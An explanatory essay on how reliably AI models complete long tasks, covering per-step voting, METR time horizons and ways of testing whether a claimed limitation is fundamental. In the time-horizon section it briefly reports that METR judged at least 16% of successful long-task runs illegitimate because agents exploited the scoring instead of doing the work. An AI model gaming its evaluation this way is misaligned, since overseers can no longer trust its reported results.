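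Checking each step helps even more than checking the finished work. A 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 37% of the time. If a perfect verifier checks every step and the model gets a second try at any step it fails, both tries fail on only one step in 10,000, and the whole task succeeds 99% of the time.

Without a verifier, a system can choose the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of using 32 solutions per problem. A majority vote over 32 separate solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Sampling 16 solutions, having the SCoRe model revise each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Self-correction can therefore add to the gain from voting, at least in a model trained for both.

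### Voting over a million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the most extreme use of voting so far, on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its system, MAKER, calls a language model separately for each move and repeats the call until one answer leads all the others by *k* votes.

Let *p* be the chance that a single vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which every wrong vote is for the same wrong move. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right move winning, and swap all the right and wrong votes. The wrong move now wins. The winner always finishes exactly *k* votes ahead, so the original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. The chance that the right move wins is therefore

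1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

When *p* is 99%, a lead of three votes gives odds of 99³, or 970,299 to 1, that the decision is right. Over 1,048,575 moves, that means about one wrong decision on average and a 34% chance of none. A lead of four raises the odds to about 96 million to 1.

| Lead required | Flawless run at 99% step accuracy | Flawless run at 99.9% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | practically 0% | practically 0% |
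| 2 votes | practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.99% |

If each vote is right 99% of the time, requiring the winning move to lead by one more vote allows a task about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The formula (1 − *e*)ⁿ still applies, but *e* is now the chance that the voting picks the wrong move, and a few more votes make that chance tiny.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, whose error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in 100. With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Models that had to write out the whole solution in one answer had failed at around eight disks.

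The model did not have to plan, because every prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. Meyerson and colleagues present the run as a test of execution and leave the discovery of strategies to later work. The short prompts also prevented self-conditioning, since the model never saw a list of its earlier answers. Asking for several moves per call would have raised the cost, because whole sequences would then have to match to count as agreement. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

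The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so a model that gets a move wrong once will probably get it right on the next call. In two trials of the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. During the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Many of these votes came from long, confused answers. The error rate rose to about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens, so the system discarded any answer that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

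### METR's time horizons

Few real tasks consist of identical steps that can be counted. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert 12 hours, and the agent may finish them much sooner.

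Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks mostly involve software, and the agents can run programs and read the error messages. A failure in METR's data is therefore a mistake that the agent did not repair, and the score does not show how many mistakes the agent repaired.

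In 2025 METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures mostly fell within the old margins of error. Growth since 2023 has been faster than the original trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's doubling time for that period as 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days, which is equivalent to horizons growing five- to elevenfold a year.

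METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months.

Estimates of the time horizon of any one model are much less certain than the direction of the trend. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to about 12 after finding a mistake in its curve fitting. Metavert also reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate because the agent had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,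 2026), describes these capabilities as increasingly difficult to measure.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always raise its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

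### Success rates with a half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon length, as a radioactive sample does with every half-life. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

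2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It would follow if a long task consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the task. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts 80% success on tasks of just under 4 hours and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. Ord thought the formula fitted METR's data well but left open whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

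Later evidence is mixed. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, so the two should grow at the same rate. According to Metavert, they have, but several other curves would predict the same. Fithian's result is harder to reconcile with a constant risk per minute. A model with a half-life of 30 minutes should succeed on 93% of 3-minute tasks and 50% of 30-minute tasks, but Fithian found tasks of those two lengths almost equally difficult. This may be partly because human time is a poor measure of how many things can go wrong. A person may spend half an hour reading documentation that a model reads in one pass.

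The formula describes one model at one point in time. It sets no upper limit on *h*, which has grown from minutes to days of human work.

### Half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and until 2026 most of it was written in the programming language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote about 535,000 lines of it in Rust in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully, so a project at this speed has to rely mainly on automatic checks.

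Such checks work unusually well when moving existing software to a new language. The new program should behave like the old one, so the same tests can run on both, and the Rust compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code before any test runs. Most mistakes then require only another attempt. A new product has no earlier version to compare with, so somebody has to decide what counts as correct. Tests also miss any behaviour that nobody thought to test. The Bun port is good evidence of what a model can do with a supervisor and strong checks, but it provides little evidence of how long the same model could work without them.

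### Where repair fails

Voting lowers accuracy when a model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one. If a model makes the same mistake on a step 60% of the time and is otherwise right, sampling until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer only 23% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt. The hard steps in Checkers Jumping were of this kind. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or mixing models to make errors less alike.

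Tasks without a verifier are a broader problem. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The lack of a verifier also makes it harder to train models on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones.

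Some tasks also cannot be split into small steps in advance. MAKER requires that someone knows what the steps are and that a model usually gets each one right. Neither condition holds for choosing a research topic or the overall design of a program.

When an action cannot be undone, the check has to come before it. MAKER settles the vote on each move before making it, and a programmer can test a risky command on a copy of the data first. Both checks take time, so people tend to reserve them for actions they already know are dangerous.

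## How to judge whether a limitation is fundamental

Models still fail at many tasks that no program can check, and it is tempting to call those failures permanent. Critics once said much the same about long multiplication and planning, and better training and written working have since removed most of both failures. A limitation is fundamental if it follows from a system's design, so that only a different design can remove it. Six questions help to tell such limits from temporary ones:

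1. Which system is the claim about?
2. Is there a proof, and do its assumptions hold for that system?
3. Does the failure shrink with size, training or thinking time?
4. Does the failure survive a change of interface, meaning a different way of giving the system the task or taking its answer?
5. Does success survive altered or disguised tasks?
6. Is the claim about how often the system succeeds, or about a guarantee?

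Any of them can lead to a wrong answer, so it is safer to ask several about the same claim.

### Which system failed

The same network can fail in one set-up and succeed in another, as GPT-5 did at multiplication with little and with much reasoning.

Writers who repeat a result often leave out the name of the system that was tested. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, gives the example of a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who added distracting text to the passages in a reading test. The best system they studied dropped from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on one set of altered passages, yet a prominent paper from 2020 still cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

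Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers that analysed pretrained models at a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which came out in 2018. A reader of this literature would be comparing the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. Bowman calls this problem underclaiming and thinks it does damage, because a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who deny it, even when they are right about the harm the system does. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

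Even when we name the system, the obvious remedy can be the wrong one. Giving GPT-5-mini a planning program reduced its failures on Sokoban corridors only modestly, because the model often described the corridor wrongly.

### A correct theorem about perceptrons

Only a proof can rule out every future version of a system, and only if those versions meet the proof's assumptions. The most famous example concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In the simple version, many small detectors each respond to part of a picture. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Learning changes only the weights and the threshold.

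Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved that such a machine cannot determine whether all the parts of a figure are connected if each detector covers only a small area. Their proof compares four figures, each made of three long horizontal lines with a short stroke at each end that joins either the top two lines or the bottom two. The whole figure is connected if the strokes join different pairs at the two ends; otherwise, one line is separate.

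At first, the top pair is joined at both ends. The figure is disconnected, so the total must be below the threshold, say by 1. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold, say by adding 2. Moving only the right stroke down must do the same, say also by adding 2. No detector covers both ends, so moving both strokes adds 4 and puts the total 3 above the threshold. The machine then classifies the figure as connected, even though the top line is now separate. Other numbers lead to the same contradiction, so no choice of weights works.

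Minsky and Papert extended the result to detectors that can each look at only a limited number of points, anywhere in the picture. On a 100-by-100 grid, some detectors would need to look at many hundreds of points. They also observed that, in experiments, making perceptrons bigger or running them longer usually hadn't helped much.

The theorem does not cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights, in which later layers can combine the outputs of distant detectors. Researchers in 1969 had no good way to train such networks, and many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Minsky and Papert encouraged this reading by adding an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers would be "sterile", though they called for research to confirm or reject it. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology.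 In 1986 backpropagation became popular for training several layers, and developers still use it to train language models today.

In an interview years later, Minsky complained of a "false rumor" that a new training method had removed the limits, and said that networks with many layers but no loops still had the problem. He had a point, since the TC⁰ bound limits a single pass of a transformer in a similar way. A chain of thought adds a loop by feeding the model's output back in. In his 1988 essay *One AI or Many*, Papert describes the standard history of the episode as a romantic story with fairytale elements, in which he has a part.

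Bowman points to a newer argument that people have read too broadly. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and something outside it. By that definition, a translation program that learned a detailed internal model of the world from text still has not learned meaning. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well the program translates, but later papers cited it as though it could.

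The lack of a proof can also mislead. No theorem prevents a transformer from multiplying two four-digit numbers in one pass, but Bai and colleagues failed to train one to do so using standard methods.

### Dreyfus on chess

If a limit comes from the design, it should remain when developers only make the same design bigger, train it longer or give it more time. Chess is a good test of this idea. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that chess programs faced a serious obstacle because they worked by counting out possible moves, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. With 30 moves available in each position, looking four moves ahead for each side means examining about 656 billion sequences. Dreyfus thought that good players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, and he doubted that programmers could reduce this ability to rules.

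Two years later a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied mostly on counting out moves very fast. Programmers also had a method for skipping sequences of moves that can't affect the choice of move, which in the best case reduces 656 billion sequences to fewer than two million. Programs played better the further they looked ahead, so checking whether more computation helped would have given the right answer.

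Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and made no prediction about later ones. He was also right that selecting promising moves is valuable. In 2017 AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to select such moves, beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

Asking the same question about the MATH benchmark in 2021 would have led to the wrong answer. Scores rose very slowly with size, but Minerva did far better a year later, mostly because of changes other than size. A failure can also shrink with size and still be fundamental. Eight-layer networks can follow more rearrangements than four-layer ones, but networks with any fixed number of layers probably have a limit.

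### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows, its competence, from what it shows in a test, its performance. Babies, for example, drop toys, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, and drop toys because they have poor control of their hands rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

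Changing the interface is one way to tell a fundamental limitation from one the interface imposes. Some image-recognition networks confidently label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle", which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same pictures and a choice of labels from the list, and the people agreed with the networks more often than chance. Language models have similar constraints. Some of their arithmetic errors depend on how the tokenizer groups digits or whether the model has to write the highest digit first.

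The comparison with people can also be unfair if it overestimates human ability. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this bias anthropofabulation and warns against it when scoring machines. Many people, too, would make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

Firestone's own example of a deep failure shows how these checks can go wrong. In a 2018 study, nine convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same or different. People learn one such problem from about six examples, but the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Firestone ruled out eyesight, the choice of answers and an unfair task as explanations for the difference. He concluded that it was probably deep, though he allowed that another test might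 show otherwise.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, used the same network designs and changed the training method. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that minimises the total error on all tasks:

Σ Lₜ(φ)

where *Lₜ* is the error on task *t*, here a particular kind of shape. Gupta and colleagues used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that give a low error after a small adjustment to each task:

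Σ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

The term α∇*Lₜ*(θ) is one short training step on a few examples of that task.

With ordinary training, networks of all three depths averaged about 50%, the same as guessing. With meta-learning on the same images, the six-layer network was almost perfect. When the researchers left one kind of shape out of training and then tested the network on it, it reached about 95% for seven of the ten kinds. Meta-learning lets a network practise on a few labelled examples before each test, which makes the comparison somewhat uneven. But Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, had already found that some pretrained transformers could do the task almost perfectly on unfamiliar images. The failure came largely from the training, which was not among the things Firestone had checked: the input, the output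 and the task.

### The object on the table

A correct answer can come from familiarity with a question, so a good test changes the question. LeCun's best-known example from 2022 shows why. In a January interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows the object will move too, but he believed that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chat models were giving users the right answer.

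By then, however, transcripts of the interview explained the point in text, so a correct answer to LeCun's exact question is weak evidence. A variation with a different answer is a better test. For example, if somebody jerks a tablecloth out from under the plates, the plates mostly stay where they are. A model that had only memorised LeCun's example would get this wrong.

The argument also had a weak premise, because a network can learn a rule from text that never states it. Writers describe waiters carrying trays and cups sliding on ships, and a network that predicts such passages well probably has to represent some of the physics behind them. In the 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun referred instead to "more complex scenarios" that a language model may never have encountered.

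Altered tasks are misleading when someone selects them because a model fails them. Bowman describes test sets built by trying questions on a model and keeping the ones it gets wrong. If the model ever makes mistakes, it necessarily scores zero on such a set, however good it is otherwise. Careful people also disagree about some questions, so one could build a set on which a competent person scores zero.

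### Success rates and guarantees

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without any guarantee that it would find the best move. Results can show that a system plays well, but only a proof can show that every move will be right. Much of the argument about arithmetic comes from confusing good performance with guaranteed correctness. GPT-6.1 Sol's perfect score on multiplication shows good performance, but it doesn't prove that the model will get every product right.

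Requiring a guarantee can lead people to reject a system that is reliable enough, since human experts don't offer one either. A guarantee may also cover only part of the task. The proof behind Mohsenvand's Sketchpad, for example, covers the arithmetic but not turning a word problem into a calculation.

### How often claimed limits fall

The examples of perceptrons, chess and the moved table make claims about limits look unreliable. Critics answer that fixes are often narrow, that benchmark questions leak into training data, and that people remember the limits that were overcome more than those that lasted. For example, Dreyfus was also sceptical about machine translation in 1965, and good general translation took about another half-century, but people retell the chess story instead.

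The same-different research supports the point about narrow fixes. Before Gupta and colleagues' work, some convolutional networks had learned the task for shapes like those in their training data. Much larger networks still did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of shape, and performed at chance on one kind. People who discounted the early successes were right for several years, although the limit turned out not to be fundamental.

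To find out how often models overcome claimed limits, we would need a list of claims made before anyone knew the outcome. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) come close to providing one in *LLLMs*. From almost 250,000 papers published between January 2022 and March 2025, they identified 14,648 that discuss limitations of language models. By early 2025 such papers made up more than 30% of all papers on language models. But the survey records only which limitations researchers discussed, not which ones later models overcame. For example, reasoning remained the topic of about 20–30% of the limitation papers on the preprint server arXiv throughout the period, although reasoning models improved greatly towards the end of it.

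The collection is probably biased, even as a list of claims. Kostikova and colleagues checked 445 abstracts by hand and found that 277 mentioned a limitation, 169 of them only briefly, for instance to justify a new method. Authors who propose a remedy have good reason to choose a limitation they can fix, so these papers may overrepresent temporary limits.

Bowman points out a bias in the other direction. Developers make sure that a new model repeats the last one's successes, but they have no such reason to check whether it repeats the failures. A failure can therefore stay in the literature long after newer models have stopped showing it.

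Nobody appears to have calculated what share of claimed limitations later systems overcame. Researchers could estimate this base rate to within about seven percentage points by choosing 200 papers that claim a limitation at random, repeating their tests on current models and publishing every result. Until somebody does this, a list of famous limitations that were overcome is poor evidence about any particular claim.

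### Reliable factual accuracy

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as facts, an error known as hallucination. Some critics think this will always make them unreliable. A model that answers only from memory cannot know what happened after its training, and that limit is inherent in answering from memory. But the model could say that it does not know, or search for the answer. We don't yet know whether a model that can consult documents and decline to answer can make false statements rarely enough to be reliable.

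Researchers have proved that hallucination is inevitable, but under broad definitions. In one common kind of proof, they number all the models in some class and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 does not give, the correct answer to question 2 as something model 2 does not give, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. As Majumdar notes, such proofs show that failure must occur but not how often it occurs. One false answer in a billion would satisfy the theorem, and in the basic version even "I don't know" counts as wrong.

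Majumdar's own limit is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove:

*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty before the model sees the input, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is the amount the input removes. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers, or 3 bits of uncertainty, and a vaguely worded question narrows them to two. The question has removed 2 of the 3 bits, so *R*\* is 2/3. A document that settles the remaining choice raises *R*\* to 1. Majumdar therefore classes factual questions, unlike creative writing, as tasks where more information could in principle close the whole gap.

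Majumdar also compared benchmark results. On some ambiguous question-answering tests, the leading models have similar scores, well below perfect. On simpler factual tests such as SimpleQA, scores are high and vary more between models. This fits the theory, but mistakes in a test's answer key could also limit all the models to about the same score.

A decisive test would use questions written after the models' training ended, with documents that answer some of them but not others. The model would have to answer at least 90% of the answerable questions, so that it could not pass by declining everything. If it then gave 3,000 answers in a row with no false ones, its error rate would be below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. Repeating this result across many subjects would refute the claim that such systems cannot be that reliable.

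If the rate of false answers instead stayed above, say, 1% for several generations of models, even with the right document in the context, the critics' case would be much stronger. But the MATH forecast shows how quickly such a plateau can end. To establish a fundamental limit, someone would have to prove a minimum rate of false answers for models that can search and can decline to answer.

### Understanding the physical world

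In his April 2026 lecture, reported by Brown University, LeCun called current systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He has no proof of this. His main argument in the 2024 interview compares amounts of data. A large training set of 10¹³ tokens holds about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, while a four-year-old's visual cortex has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as many.

*Highlights* reports a lower estimate for the optic nerve, which would reduce the ratio to about five, and notes that the real information content is probably far smaller. More importantly, the comparison applies to models that learn only from text, so we can learn little from it about an autoregressive model that also trains on pictures and video.

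LeCun objects to learning from video by predicting every detail, and he reports that his group at Meta tried this for about ten years without getting good representations of images or video. That is serious evidence against the methods they tried, but the same-different networks also failed for years before a change in training helped.

A direct test of whether a system has a world model is to ask it to predict the results of actions. Researchers could show a system unfamiliar objects through a camera, propose a push, and ask which objects will slide, tip over or stay put. They could then make the push and compare the result with the predictions of the system and of ordinary adults. LeCun and his critics would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a language model. Otherwise, he could say that a successful system with a separate predictor was no longer a pure language model.

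LeCun also gives a harder test. He says a ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. His claim would be false if an autoregressive model with no separate world model could control a robot to do this after one demonstration, and then repeat it in unfamiliar kitchens. The best evidence for his claim would be ever larger autoregressive models that kept failing while a system of the kind he proposes succeeded with the same robot and training data. Both systems would also need to take the prediction test, because a robot that drops a plate may just have a poor grip.
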